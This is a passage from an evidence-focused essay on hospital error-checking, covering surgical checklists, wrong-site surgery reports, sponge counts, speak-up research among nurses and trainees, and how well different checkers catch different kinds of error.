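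Many supporters of checklists blame poor use. Nearly all of Ontario's large community hospitals reported using the checklist in 99 or 100 per cent of operations. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* summarises an editorial on the Ontario results by Lucian Leape, who led the Boston study of drug errors. Even if the figures are accurate, they do not show how teams used the checklist during the study, because they cover the first half of 2013. The hospitals adopted their checklists between 2008 and 2010, and the outcome data end a few months after each adoption.

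When researchers check directly, they often find that checklists are used inconsistently. *Compliance and completeness of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist*, a 2026 audit at a neurosurgical centre in Nepal, found that staff had not filled in the checklist for 38 per cent of emergency operations and had paused before the first cut in only 67 per cent. Lifebox's *Checking In On the Checklist* lists obstacles that include introducing the checklist without enough support, failing to adapt it to local conditions and the belief that it takes too long.

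Poor use explains a checklist's weak effect only if proper use works, and the evidence that it does is weaker than it looks. In the SURPASS trial, patients whose checklists were more complete than the median had 7.1 complications per 100, against 11.7 for those with less complete ones. Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World* describes a 2012 study of the WHO checklist that found a similar pattern. Emergencies could produce this pattern even if the checklist did nothing, because the team has less time for forms and the patients are sicker. In SURPASS, both groups also had fewer complications than the 16.7 per 100 among all patients treated after hospitals introduced the checklist, so the patients with sampled checklists were probably not typical.

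Outcomes can also improve during a study for unrelated reasons. Haynes and colleagues had no comparison hospitals, but they kept the project under a year and argue that surgery seldom improves so much so quickly. SURPASS had comparison hospitals, which make a general trend a less likely explanation, although the hospitals were not randomly assigned. Haugen's study randomised the order in which five specialties adopted the checklist. This guards better against a general trend, but five specialties are too few for randomisation to balance other differences reliably. A general improvement cannot easily explain the Ontario result, because it would have made the checklist look better.

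Correct use of preventive antibiotics across the eight hospitals rose from 56 to 83 per cent, and wound infections fell from 6.2 to 3.4 per cent. At one of the poorer hospitals, antibiotic use rose from 30 to 96 per cent and infections fell from 20.5 to 3.6 per cent. The checklist seems to have helped there largely by prompting staff to take a neglected step. Without that hospital, the overall complication rate would have fallen from about 10 to 7 per cent instead of from 11 to 7.

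At another site, in a high-income country, complications fell from 11.6 to 7.0 per cent after the checklist was adopted. Prompts to carry out safety steps cannot explain this fall, because staff completed all six of the steps that the researchers tracked in 94.1 per cent of operations before the checklist and 94.2 per cent after it. The checklist's team introductions and discussions may have improved teamwork, which the researchers could not measure. Staff may also have tried harder because they knew about the study, or the fall may have had nothing to do with the checklist.

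One research group tried to separate the effect of teamwork from that of the checklist. Patient Safety Solutions reports that 23.6 per cent of the group's earlier patients had an adverse event, compared with 15.9 per cent after staff had team training and 8.2 per cent when trained staff also used a checklist. The training and the checklist may both have helped, but the comparison with earlier patients was not randomised. Training alone does not settle the Ontario dispute either, since 97 of the 101 hospitals there used an educational programme or other special effort to introduce the checklist.

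Recent reviews do not necessarily settle the matter. *Implementation of Surgical Safety Checklists in Orthopaedic Surgery* (2025) includes studies selected partly by how often they had been cited, and it emphasises landmark trials. This method favours famous results, whether or not they hold up elsewhere.

Hospitals where staff often forget to give antibiotics have good reason to expect fewer infections if staff actually use a checklist, but hospitals that already carry out the basic steps reliably have less reason to expect an improvement. In either case, requiring staff to complete a form is not enough.

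### Operations on the wrong side

Outcome studies are a poor way to judge checks of the patient's identity and the surgical site, because wrong-side operations are too rare to affect the overall complication rate. Researchers have instead studied incident reports, most of which describe mistakes that someone noticed in time.

Many wrong-side errors begin in paperwork. Panesar, Cleary and colleagues (2009), in *The WHO checklist*, sorted 726 reports made to a British national database over a year. In 353 (48.6 per cent), the theatre list gave the wrong side, and in another 150 the consent form did. Only 46 reports described surgery on the wrong side. As with other incident reports, these proportions may not hold for all errors.

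*Can the surgical checklist reduce the risk of wrong site surgery* (Panesar, Noble and colleagues, 2011) examined 316 orthopaedic reports from 2008 that hospitals had filed as wrong-site surgery. Only 133 of the reports actually concerned wrong-site surgery. Two reviewers then judged how many of those incidents the WHO checklist could have prevented.

| Error | Incidents | Judged preventable |
|---|---|---|
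| Wrong side on consent form | 52 | 4 |
| Wrong side on theatre list | 51 | 0 |
| Nerve block on wrong side | 12 | 12 |
| Wrong side marked on patient | 9 | 4 |
| Prosthesis for wrong side | 5 | 5 |
| Surgery on wrong side | 3 | 3 |
| Wrong patient | 1 | 0 |
| All | 133 | 28 (21.1%) |

The 28 preventable incidents included 10 of the 12 that harmed a patient. The overall share is low because of the paperwork errors, such as a clerk typing the wrong side the week before, which a checklist read in the theatre cannot prevent. The team can still stop the surgeon from acting on such an error, but in nearly all of these cases someone had already done that. The 21.1 per cent therefore does not measure the share of wrong-side errors that a team using the checklist would catch.

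The figure of 10 out of 12 is more relevant to patients, but it is only the reviewers' judgement of what might have happened. They worked from anonymous reports that often lacked detail, and they could not question the staff involved. The two reviewers agreed almost perfectly, but both could have overestimated how carefully a real team would use the checklist. With only 12 cases, sampling error alone means the true share could be anywhere from about 52 to 98 per cent.

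In both of the harmful incidents judged not preventable, the consent form gave the wrong side. A theatre list copied from that form will repeat the error, so the team needs to check the side against a separate source, such as the scan, the clinic notes or the patient. The timing of the check also matters for nerve blocks, because the anaesthetist often gives the injection before the surgeon's pause.

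In 2009, Haugen, Murugesh and colleagues surveyed surgical staff at a Norwegian hospital that had not yet introduced a checklist (*A survey of surgical team members’ perceptions of near misses*, 2013). Of the 275 who replied, 81 per cent had at some point been unsure of the side or site of an operation, 43 per cent had seen a patient in the wrong position and 19 per cent had seen the wrong patient in the theatre. Staff also complained that the electronic operating plan sometimes gave the wrong procedure or site.

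Only 58 per cent of the surgeons recalled uncertainty about the site, compared with 96 per cent of the theatre nurses. Surgeons may have less reason for doubt because they have examined the patient, or nurses may have noticed problems the surgeons missed. The survey cannot give an error rate because the respondents averaged 19 years of experience and several may have remembered the same patient.

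Haugen and colleagues also cite a survey of 1,050 surgeons, in which 173 said they had been about to operate on the wrong site when someone warned them, and 217 said they had operated on the wrong site at least once. If colleagues caught nearly all such errors, far more surgeons should remember a warning than a wrong-site operation. However, surgeons may forget warnings, whereas they are unlikely to forget operating on the wrong site.

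### Counting sponges and instruments

Nurses count the sponges, needles and instruments before an operation, repeatedly during it and again before the surgeon finishes closing. If something is missing, the team searches the drapes, the rubbish and the wound, and may take an X-ray.

In *The frequency and significance of discrepancies in the surgical count* (Greenberg and colleagues, 2008), physicians observed 148 planned operations. Staff made an average of 16.6 counts per operation, which took 8.6 minutes in total. In 19 operations, or about one in eight, at least one count differed from the one before it. The 29 discrepancies took an average of 13 minutes each to resolve. Fifty-nine per cent involved a misplaced item, and most of the rest were errors in the written record.

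The best-known estimate of the count's catch rate, or sensitivity, is 77 per cent. It comes from *Managing the prevention of retained surgical instruments* (Egorova, Moskowitz and colleagues, 2008), which used reports from 153,263 operations. The final count did not add up in 1,062 of them. According to *Retained surgical sponges, needles and instruments* (Hariharan and Lobo, 2013), the estimate is based on 22 items that staff left in a patient or would have left without the count, 17 of which the final count revealed.

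However, Egorova and colleagues found that the counts prevented only 54 per cent of retained items, or 12 of the 22. In about five cases, then, the count was wrong but the item still stayed in the patient. To prevent these cases, hospitals need better searches and X-rays, since more accurate counting would not have helped.

The 77 per cent estimate is based on 22 items, so chance alone leaves a range of about 55 to 92 per cent. The true figure may be lower, because a patient can carry a sponge for years without symptoms and some misses may not have been discovered. On the other hand, the estimate covers only the final count. Greenberg's observers saw about 17 misplaced items in just 148 operations, and some of those might have stayed in the patient if an earlier count had not sent staff looking for them.

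Only 1.6 per cent of the wrong final counts meant that an item was in the patient, and the rest were false alarms. If each wrong count took 13 minutes to resolve, as in Greenberg's operations, staff spent about 230 hours on them, or 19 hours for every retained item they prevented. Routine counting takes far longer, at 8.6 minutes per operation or about 1,800 hours for each retained item prevented, though this leaves out any that the earlier counts prevented.

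A correct count does not guarantee that nothing was left inside the patient. At the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota, staff began to X-ray patients routinely after operations on body cavities. Hariharan and Lobo report that surgeons there left 34 items behind in 191,168 operations between 2003 and 2006. The routine X-rays found 20 of these, all in cases where staff had recorded the count as correct, so the count had revealed at most 14 of the 34, or 41 per cent. This is lower than the other estimate of 77 per cent partly because the X-rays exposed misses that other hospitals might never have discovered. The Mayo figure also seems to leave out most items that staff recovered before closing the wound, which the other estimate counts as successes.

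*Retained surgical sponges* (Steelman, Shaw and colleagues, 2018) examined 319 sponges left in patients at American healthcare facilities, most of which had reported the cases voluntarily. Staff had done a count in 247 cases and recorded it as correct in 199 of them (80.6 per cent). These reports cannot be used to measure the sensitivity of counts, because they leave out every sponge that a count helped staff to recover, though Steelman and colleagues call the result consistent with a sensitivity of 77 per cent.

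A count can come out right with a sponge still in the patient if a counting mistake hides the loss. In a bench test described in *Evaluation of radiofrequency electronic system in intraoperative monitoring of surgical textiles*, people counted 35 batches of gauze pads by hand. They got four batches wrong, three by counting one too few and one by counting one too many. In an operation, counting one too many would conceal one missing pad. The paper reports a sensitivity of 99.72 per cent for the hand count, which is so high because it is calculated per pad. The counters got 11 per cent of the batches wrong, even without the interruptions of a real operation.

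Machines can prevent some of these mistakes. Hariharan and Lobo describe a randomised trial of 298 patients in which staff who scanned bar-coded sponges found significantly more discrepancies than staff who counted by hand. The Mayo Clinic later added a similar system to its manual counts and reported no retained sponges in the next 18 months. The manual count is still the main safeguard, according to *Repurposing a commercial artificial intelligence vision platform for automated surgical instrument identification* (2026), an early test of software that recognises instruments by camera.

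Other hospitals use sponges with a radio chip that staff can detect through the patient's body. Staff had used a detector in nine of the cases that Steelman and colleagues studied. It found the sponge in eight of them, but usually only after the surgeon had closed the wound. In six of those eight, staff had already recorded the sponge count as correct. In one case the alarm sounded and the staff ignored it.

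## Getting a physician to act on an objection

Noticing an error protects the patient only if somebody changes the order or stops the procedure. The checker has to notice the problem, decide to speak, get the physician to take the objection seriously, and see the order changed before it is carried out. If each step succeeded 80 per cent of the time, only 41 per cent of errors would be corrected.

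A checker may notice a problem and keep quiet. Stanford Health Care's *Patient Safety Lessons Learned* describes an urgent case in which a nurse thought a dose was high but did not want to challenge the physician publicly at the bedside. The physician, who was new to the area, had assumed the nurses would make any necessary adjustment.

Other objections are voiced but don't prevent the error. MDDUS's *Axing the totem pole*, from a British organisation that gives doctors legal support, describes a medical student who told two surgeons that she thought they were operating on the wrong side. They carried on and removed the wrong kidney. In another case, a senior pressed a junior doctor to inject vincristine, a cancer drug, into the fluid around the spine, where it is usually fatal. The junior objected but gave the injection, and the 18-year-old patient died. The junior had the syringe and could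 have refused, though refusing is harder than voicing a concern.

An error can still reach the patient after the physician accepts an objection to it. If a physician agrees to lower a heparin dose but leaves for an emergency before entering the change, the nurse on the next shift may give the old dose.

### Two telephone experiments with nurses

In 1966, the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and colleagues tested whether nurses would carry out an order for a plainly excessive dose. A man posing as a doctor the nurses did not know telephoned 22 nurses on hospital wards. He asked each to give a patient 20 mg of an unfamiliar drug, in fact a harmless placebo, and promised to sign the order later. The label gave a maximum daily dose of 10 mg, and hospital rules did not allow such orders by telephone. Twenty-one of the nurses set out to give the drug before an observer stopped them.

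According to JoVE, a publisher of science videos, Hofling's team also described the situation to other nurses and students for comparison. In written answers, 10 of 12 nurses and all 21 students said they would not give the drug.

According to Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)*, about half of the nurses who complied had noticed the overdose but went ahead because they assumed that a doctor's dose must be safe. The others had not noticed the dose, so they saw no reason to object.

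Rank and Jacobson repeated Hofling's experiment in 1977, but their caller used the name of a real physician the nurses knew and ordered an overdose of Valium, a familiar sedative. The nurses could also consult colleagues. *Hofling et al. (1966)*, a set of student revision notes from Get Revising, reports that 2 of 18 nurses (11 per cent) obeyed, compared with 95 per cent in the original experiment.

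The gap is far too large to be due to chance, but the comparison cannot show which differences caused it, because the drug, the caller's name, the chance to consult, the hospitals and the decade all differed. Nurses in 1977 may simply have been more willing to question a physician.

Better noticing alone probably does not explain the result. At most about 12 of Hofling's 22 nurses noticed the overdose, including the one who refused, and about 11 of those 12 obeyed anyway. If using a familiar drug had made all 18 of Rank and Jacobson's nurses notice the overdose but they had obeyed at the same rate, 16 or 17 would have obeyed. These numbers are small, and Hofling's nurses reported what they had noticed only afterwards. Still, Rank and Jacobson's nurses seem to have been more willing to act on what they noticed. A nurse who has given Valium many times has better grounds for doubting the order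 than one who has only read a label, and a colleague can confirm that the dose is too high.

Both experiments measured only whether nurses would carry out the order, so they don't show how a real physician responds to an objection.

### Trainees facing a senior's mistake

In a simulation, researchers can have a senior physician make a planned error in front of the team. In *Challenging authority during a life-threatening crisis* (Sydor, Bould and Naik, 2013), a supervisor ordered a blood transfusion for a patient who had refused one under any circumstances for religious reasons. Most of the anaesthesia trainees complied, and most did not question the order even when the researchers had set up a less hierarchical team.

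The trainees did not need to know more medicine than their supervisor to see the problem, because the patient had already made the decision. Deference may not fully explain their silence, since some may have thought that saving the patient's life mattered more than respecting the refusal.

A more inclusive senior physician may not be enough to change this. In *Power and conflict*, Friedman, Hayter and Everett (2015) scripted a senior anaesthetist to make wrong decisions while behaving either hierarchically or inclusively. Residents (physicians in specialist training) were not significantly more likely to challenge the inclusive one. A single simulation could miss a modest effect, but the result gives hospitals little reason to rely on inclusive behaviour alone.

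Some staff who seem to defer to a physician have not noticed the error. In *A multi institution longitudinal randomised control trial of speaking up* (2024), Canadian respiratory therapy students faced two planted errors several months apart. In the first, a senior anaesthetist kept trying to insert a breathing tube while the patient deteriorated. The anaesthetist ignored or dismissed the student's early objections, so the researchers counted a challenge as successful only if the student objected clearly three times. Thirty-seven of 50 students (74 per cent) did so.

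In the later simulation, a physician broke sterile technique three times while inserting a line into an artery. The third time, the physician dropped the line in a rubbish bin and took it out again. Only 19 of 34 students (56 per cent) succeeded in challenging the physician, usually after the line had been in the bin. Some of the others had looked straight at the physician during a breach. In the discussions afterwards, they could not remember the breach and insisted that they had not noticed it, although almost all understood why it was wrong.

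The students had been told to check a ventilator, and people who concentrate on one task can miss something obvious but unexpected. Telling everyone to be more assertive will not help a person who has not seen the problem, so a hospital that wants to catch breaches of sterility should give one person the job of watching for them.

The actor's behaviour also affects these results. In *A behavioural study of obedience in health professional students*, the actors playing physicians tended to be dismissive when they should have been authoritative, and the staff running the simulation wondered whether this made it easier for students to object.

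Surveys make clinicians look more willing to speak up. AMA's *To err is human. To speak up?* describes a survey of about 900 interns and residents, who read about a breach of sterility during the insertion of a line into a large vein. About nine in ten said they would speak up if the person responsible was a nurse, an intern or a resident. These answers may overstate what they would do, since saying so on a form carries no risk. The written answers in Hofling's study were just as reassuring.

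People report speaking up less when asked what they actually do. AACN's *Cultures of Silence Threaten Patient Safety, Innovation* (2026) surveyed more than 3,500 American clinicians and administrators, and 32 per cent said they speak up when they see colleagues do something potentially harmful, up from 10 per cent in 2005. Crucial Learning, a company that sells communication training, co-sponsored both surveys. The increase is encouraging, but it could reflect a change in what people feel they should answer.

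Junior staff may keep quiet because objecting could harm their careers. Guraya, Ennab and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 healthcare professionals in Dubai for *‘If You Don't Speak Up, It Will Eat You Up’*. Some, mainly residents, described speaking up as a threat to their professional survival. A resident may depend on the senior they challenge for assessments and references, so an unwelcome objection can hurt them even if it is correct.

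### Training people to speak up

Speak-up training has had mixed results, and the studies from 2025 and 2026 do not settle whether it works. *Effectiveness of an Immersive Virtual Reality Simulation Speak-Up Training Program* (2025) compared virtual-reality training with lectures and discussion for 36 newly qualified nurses. Changes in the clarity of their communication did not differ significantly between the groups. The study did not randomise the nurses, and it was small enough that it could easily have missed a real benefit. In *Development and Evaluation of a “Speak-Up” Program for Patient Safety* (2025), 23 of 28 nursing students stayed silent in one of the scenarios.

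The Canadian trial randomly assigned some students to an extra computer simulation in which they had to persuade a physician to change a patient's treatment. In the breathing-tube scenario, 78 per cent of these students succeeded, compared with 70 per cent of the others, a difference that chance could explain. In the later scenario, both groups succeeded 56 per cent of the time. All the students had learned to escalate with the words "concerned", "uncomfortable" and "safety", but only three of 34 used any part of this formula in the later scenario.

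Success rates differed much more between the students' schools than between the training groups. In the breathing-tube scenario, 19 of 20 students succeeded at one school and 18 of 30 at the other. Staff at the more successful school pointed to an instructor who had encouraged students to challenge authority from the start of their course. Long practice with a mentor may work better than a short exercise, but the researchers thought of this explanation after seeing the results, and the schools may have differed in other ways.

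Earlier trials also disagree. *Simulation-based education to train learners to "speak up" in the clinical environment* (Oner, Fisher and Atallah, 2018) found that simulation training did not change maternity nurses' speaking-up scores. *Challenging authority during an emergency* (Friedman, Perelman and McLuckie, 2017) found that residents taught specific ways to challenge a supervisor did better than those given general teamwork training. Part of the contrast with the Canadian trial may be due to its control group, which had also practised how to object.

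*Assertive communication training for nurses to speak up* (Chen, Wu and Kang, 2023) combined 11 studies and found that training improved nurses' behaviour but not their attitudes or confidence. Guraya and colleagues conclude from the reviews that the gains are small, uneven and hard to maintain. Training probably helps some people in some settings, but a hospital should not assume that a course has fixed the problem. It can check by planting errors several months after the course, without telling staff what kind to expect.

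Another approach is to change what the senior physician does. *Feeling better informed and more confident to speak up* (Tschan, Timm-Holzer and colleagues, 2026) studied 371 operations in three Swiss hospitals, 165 before surgeons began holding a short briefing during the operation and 206 after. The surgeon paused for 30 to 90 seconds to explain the current situation, the next steps and possible problems, and then to invite questions and concerns.

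Afterwards, team members rated how easily they could have spoken up, on a scale from 1 to 7. The adjusted average rose from 5.91 to 6.28 among the technicians assisting at the table, from 5.75 to 6.09 among anaesthesia staff and from 5.81 to 6.09 among circulating staff, but did not change among residents. Anaesthesia staff also felt better informed (their average rose from 4.83 to 5.55), which could help them notice problems as well as mention them.

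These are small changes in how people rated their own willingness to speak up. The study did not count objections, and it had no comparison group. Ratings were already close to 6 before the briefings, but Sydor's trainees show that willingness in principle may mean little when a senior gives a wrong order. Two registered randomised trials may add evidence. Gazi University's *Evaluation of the Efficiency of a Training Program* covers 76 new nurses, and the University of Manchester's *Using IF-THEN plans to support healthcare professionals in raising patient safety concerns* tests whether it helps to plan in advance when and how to object. The Manchester trial will also rely on self-reports, because it asks participants how often they raise concerns.

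A checker may also need another way to raise a concern when a physician does not answer or listen. *Implementation and survey evaluation of a new safety concern escalation pathway* (2025) describes a formal route for nursing staff who cannot reach the responsible clinician or who think an order is unsafe. Its premise is that communication training alone is not enough.

### Nurses with authority to stop a procedure

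With the central-line checklist, nurses could go further and stop the physician. A central line is a tube that a physician inserts into a large vein, and bacteria that enter with it can cause a dangerous bloodstream infection. At Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore, Sean Berenholtz, Peter Pronovost and colleagues gave intensive care nurses a checklist of precautions, such as hand washing and sterile drapes. If a physician skipped one, the nurse could halt the procedure unless it was an emergency.

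They reported in 2004 that nurses had intervened in 12 of 38 procedures (32 per cent) during the first month. This figure doesn't measure the share of errors the nurses caught, but it shows that they used their authority often, whereas participants in many simulations stayed silent.

The arrangement helps with all four steps. The nurse knows from the list what to watch for and has a duty to speak up as part of the role. The hospital's backing gives the physician a reason to listen, and the procedure stops whether or not the physician agrees. The arrangement also works when the checker is less expert, because a nurse doesn't need to know how to insert the line to see whether the physician has washed their hands.

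Infections in the Johns Hopkins unit fell from 11.3 per 1,000 catheter-days (days with a catheter in place) in early 1998 to zero in late 2002. In a comparison unit at the same hospital, the rate fell from 5.7 to 1.6. But the first unit had also trained its staff, put all the supplies on one cart and begun asking every day whether each patient still needed the catheter, so the results cannot show how much of the improvement was due to nurses' power to stop physicians.

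Pronovost and colleagues introduced a similar package in intensive care units across Michigan and published results from 103 of them in 2006. The median infection rate fell from 2.7 per 1,000 catheter-days to zero within three months. The mean, which is more sensitive to the worst units, fell from 7.7 to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months. The study had no comparison group.

Attempts to reproduce this result have had mixed success. In an American trial that Jill Marsteller and colleagues published in 2012, hospitals were randomly assigned to start a similar programme in their intensive care units, 45 in all, either immediately or later. Infections fell significantly more in the units that started first. During a national programme in England called Matching Michigan, the infection rate in adult units fell from 3.7 to 1.48 per 1,000 catheter-days over 20 months. However, Julian Bion and colleagues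 reported in 2013 that infections did not fall any faster after units received the training. Infections that patients had acquired before intensive care fell in parallel, which also suggests a wider trend.

The whole package therefore probably prevents infections in units that do not already follow the precautions. None of these studies isolates the effect of the nurses' authority, but the 12 interventions in Baltimore make it plausible that this authority helped.

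### How false alarms use up a physician's attention

A physician's willingness to listen depends partly on how often earlier objections were right. Suppose a checker reviews 1,000 orders, of which 50 contain errors. The checker catches 80 per cent of the errors but also flags 10 per cent of the correct orders. That produces 40 justified objections and 95 false alarms, so only about 30 per cent of the objections are right, even though the checker judges most orders correctly.

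The table shows what happens when one of these assumptions changes.

| Situation | Justified objections | False alarms | Share justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| Checker catches every error | 50 | 95 | 34% |
| Checker flags 5% of correct orders | 40 | About 48 | 46% |
| Only 10 of the 1,000 orders contain errors | 8 | 99 | 7% |

Halving the false alarms makes the checker more credible than catching every error would, because correct orders far outnumber wrong ones. The last row shows the risk of adding a checker to work that is already good. With the same skill, the checker's objections are right 7 per cent of the time instead of 30 per cent, so a physician who dismisses them all will be right 93 per cent of the time.

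False alarms can also lower the catch rate later. After five mistaken objections in a row, a nurse may not raise a sixth, or a physician who heard the first five may ignore it.

### Accepted advice and overridden warnings

Hospitals often judge pharmacists by how much of their advice physicians accept. In a 1999 study by Leape and colleagues, a pharmacist joined the rounds of an intensive care unit in Boston, and physicians accepted 362 of 366 recommendations about drug orders (99 per cent). Preventable adverse drug events caused by ordering fell by 66 per cent, which is much better evidence that the advice was useful than the acceptance rate is.

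A physician may accept advice because it is right, because it makes little difference, or because arguing would take longer. Pharmacists may also learn to raise only the points they expect physicians to accept. Near-universal acceptance of routine changes, such as the automatic potassium chloride substitutions in Jeddah, would not show how good the pharmacists' judgement was.

In the example of 135 objections, 40 are justified and 95 are false alarms. A physician who accepts them all corrects 40 errors but also changes 95 correct orders, some of which may become dangerous. The acceptance rate is 100 per cent. A more careful physician might accept 36 of the justified objections and 19 of the false alarms. This lowers the acceptance rate to 41 per cent, although the physician corrects nearly as many errors and changes far fewer correct orders.

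Rejection is equally ambiguous, because clinicians are sometimes right to dismiss a warning. Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed the research on drug safety alerts in 2006 and found that clinicians overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of them. In 2014, Karen Nanji and colleagues reported that clinicians at American outpatient practices overrode about 53 per cent of some 157,000 alerts. Reviewers examined a sample of these overrides and judged that also about 53 per cent were appropriate. On those figures, clinicians wrongly dismissed roughly a quarter of all the alerts.

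To find out whether objections are right, a hospital can have independent experts judge a sample of them without knowing how the physician responded. The sample should include both accepted and rejected objections, since otherwise it will miss either the correct objections that physicians rejected or the wrong ones that they accepted.

Making a warning harder to override gets more orders changed, but it also makes a false alarm more harmful. In a randomised trial published in 2010, Brian Strom and colleagues tested software that almost completely blocked physicians from ordering warfarin together with an antibiotic that can increase bleeding. Physicians gave up the order after 57 per cent of these blocks, compared with 14 per cent of the less forceful warnings in the control group. The researchers stopped the trial early because the block had delayed treatment that four patients needed.

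## Which errors a less expert checker can find

How much a checker can catch depends on what they would need in order to recognise each error. The nurses at Johns Hopkins could see whether a physician had washed their hands, but they often could not have told whether the physician was treating the wrong disease.

Errors in heparin treatment differ in what a checker needs to know or see to catch them. If a nurse sets the pump to the wrong rate, a colleague can find the error by comparing the screen with the drug label. If the physician orders ten times the usual dose, the checker has to know the usual range or look it up. If the dose is right for a patient of 85 kg but the patient in the bed plainly weighs much less, the checker has to have seen the patient. Once the patient starts to bleed, a nurse can tell that something is wrong without knowing what. But if the physician has mistaken a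 torn aorta for a clot in the lung, only someone able to make the diagnosis is likely to object before the patient gets worse.

A checker can find many errors in more than one of these ways. If a mistyped weight leads to an overdose, a pharmacist could catch the error by reading an earlier note, a nurse could catch it by looking at the patient, and either could catch it from an abnormal clotting test. A hospital can also make an error easier to find, as with the software rule that halts daily methotrexate orders.

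### Experiments with several kinds of planted error

An experiment that White, Trbovich and colleagues reported in 2010 shows how much the type of error matters. It took place in a Canadian hospital's outpatient chemotherapy unit, where a second nurse used a paper checklist to check each infusion pump's settings. The researchers first watched 13 nurses for 30 hours. The nurses did not routinely compare the drug label with the patient's wristband, although the instruction to do so was at the top of the checklist.

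The researchers then wrote a revised checklist and compared it with the existing one in a simulation. Ten nurses each checked 14 pumps, seven with each list, while looking after their own patients and dealing with interruptions from actors. The revised list had a separate item for comparing the name and record number on the wristband with those on the label. It also had a general reminder of the "five rights" (right patient, drug, dose, route and time) and a graphic prompting nurses to stop and consider whether the order made sense.

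| Planted error | Caught with existing list | Caught with revised list |
|---|---|---|
| Pump programmed wrongly | 54 of 60 (90%) | 48 of 60 (80%) |
| Wrong patient | 3 of 20 (15%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Drug label does not match order | 9 of 20 (45%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Wrong clinical decision | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

The count of 54 comes from a published correction, which also withdrew the overall totals because they gave more weight to the types of error the researchers had planted most often.

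The explicit identity step raised detection of wrong-patient errors by 65 percentage points. The nurses already knew how to read a wristband, so the step must have worked by getting them to do it at the right moment. Both checklists told nurses to compare the label with the order, but neither specified which details to compare. Nurses caught a much smaller share of label mismatches than of errors in pump settings, each of which had its own item. The changes in detection of pump errors and label mismatches were small enough to be due to chance.

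The general reminder had no measurable effect. No nurse found a wrong clinical decision with either list. Finding one required judging the order against knowledge of chemotherapy protocols and the particular patient. The nurses may have lacked that knowledge, or they may have been too busy matching numbers to use it. The experiment doesn't show which, though the second explanation would fit Pfeiffer's doubt that people switch easily between comparing and judging. Only ten nurses from one unit took part, so the true detection rate could be somewhat above zero.

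In another part of the redesign, the researchers rearranged the list so that the second nurse would read the pump before seeing what it was supposed to show. Detection did not improve. They concluded that they had only moved the problem to a later step, because nurses now copied a wrong setting onto the list and then saw what they expected when they compared the list with the order.

Even with the explicit step, nurses missed a fifth of the wrong-patient errors. In a separate laboratory simulation, nurses corrected 88 per cent of wrong-patient errors with a pump that had a bar-code reader and 46 per cent with a traditional pump. The pumps were not connected to the medical record, so the nurse still had to notice that the identity on the screen differed from the wristband.

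A second nurse also helps more with some errors than with others. Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018), in *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, tested 43 pairs of emergency and intensive-care nurses in a simulation. ECRI, a patient-safety organisation, gives the results for each type of error in *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly*. With a single check, 54 per cent caught a wrong vial, and with a double check all of them did. For a wrong dose based on the patient's weight, the rates were only 9 and 33 per cent.

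A nurse can catch a wrong drug by comparing the name on the vial with the order. To catch a wrong dose, the nurse has to look up the patient's weight and repeat the calculation, or know the drug well enough to sense that the amount is odd. If two nurses check the dose and neither repeats the calculation, both will miss the error.

The split also explains why people have read this small trial so differently. Seven of 21 pairs caught the dosing error, against two of 22 nurses working alone, a difference that chance could explain. A reviewer who looks only at the doses will find no significant benefit from a second nurse, but the result for the wrong vial is much stronger. Neither result shows what happens on a real ward.

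### Same information, different catches

In Boston, nurses caught allergies that pharmacists missed, probably because only the nurses had the information. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, everyone had the same information, and the professions still caught different errors. In that study, 86 pairs of staff at a Swiss hospital prepared morphine for a mannequin, all with the same electronic record, drug cabinet and syringes.

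Of the 24 pairs of physicians, 75 per cent noticed the allergy in the record, compared with 47 per cent of the 62 pairs made up of nurses or of a nurse and a healthcare assistant. The pairs with nurses were better at checking physical objects. They noticed an expired bottle in 69 per cent of sessions, against 46 per cent for physicians, and 77 per cent chose the right syringe, against 33 per cent. The difference in noticing the expired bottle is only just statistically significant and could be due to chance, given the many comparisons, but the difference in choosing the syringe is too large to dismiss as chance.

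Habit is a likely explanation, since physicians read the record when they decide on a treatment and nurses handle bottles and syringes on every shift. A hospital that gives nurses access to the allergy record should therefore also tell them when to look at it. A physician and a nurse together might catch more errors than two physicians or two nurses did, but the exercise had no mixed pairs.

The pairs also concentrated on the dose. Ninety-five per cent drew up the right volume of morphine, but during the double check only 48 per cent verified the dose, 24 per cent the patient's identity and 9 per cent the route. The typical pair completed only one of the seven steps the assessors looked for. Forty per cent did not notice that the name and date of birth on the wristband differed slightly from those in the record.

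The next table sets the best available catch rate beside each thing a checker might need.

| What the checker needs | Example | Best measured catch rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second source to compare | The pump rate differs from the label, or the theatre list and the scan give different knees | 80–90% of wrong pump settings, by chemotherapy nurses | Performance on a real ward, where errors are much rarer |
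| A known rule or range | The dose is ten times the usual maximum | 59% of planted prescribing errors, by Dutch hospital pharmacies | Separate rates for doses, interactions and other errors |
| Knowledge of this patient | The chart gives 85 kg for a much lighter patient | No usable figure | Planted errors that contradict what staff can see |
| A visible bad result | The patient bleeds or becomes confused | No usable figure | A count of the declines that staff missed |
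| Judgement equal to the physician's | The physician treats a torn aorta as a clot | 0 of 30 wrong clinical decisions with either list, by chemotherapy nurses | Larger tests, and tests of pharmacists |

These rates come from different people doing different tasks, so their order is more reliable than the size of the gaps between them. Some of the Dutch errors may have needed more than a rule to find. Some of the wrong chemotherapy decisions might have been easy to find by comparing the order with the protocol, without a physician's judgement. Staff in Boston intercepted 70 per cent of physicians' wrong doses, which is higher than the Dutch figure but leaves out any wrong doses that the researchers missed.

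It would not be hard to get the missing figure for how often checkers catch errors because they know the patient. White and colleagues already used actors as patients, so researchers could give an actor who weighs 58 kg a chart that lists the weight as 85 kg and count how many nurses object.

### Signs of decline

A visible bad result can reveal an error that nobody could have found in the order. If a physician orders heparin for a patient with an unrecognized torn aorta, a nurse who sees the patient's blood pressure falling can get a physician to look again, even without suspecting the tear.

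Nurses often notice a patient's decline before the measurements show it. According to Douw, Schoonhoven and colleagues (2015), in *Nurses’ worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients*, they often recognise it through intuition rather than by routinely measuring vital signs. *Nurses as guardians of time*, a review of nursing in geriatrics, says that subtle changes in older patients often come hours or days before an obvious decline. A nurse who notices these changes could therefore gain the patient a good deal of time, if somebody responds.

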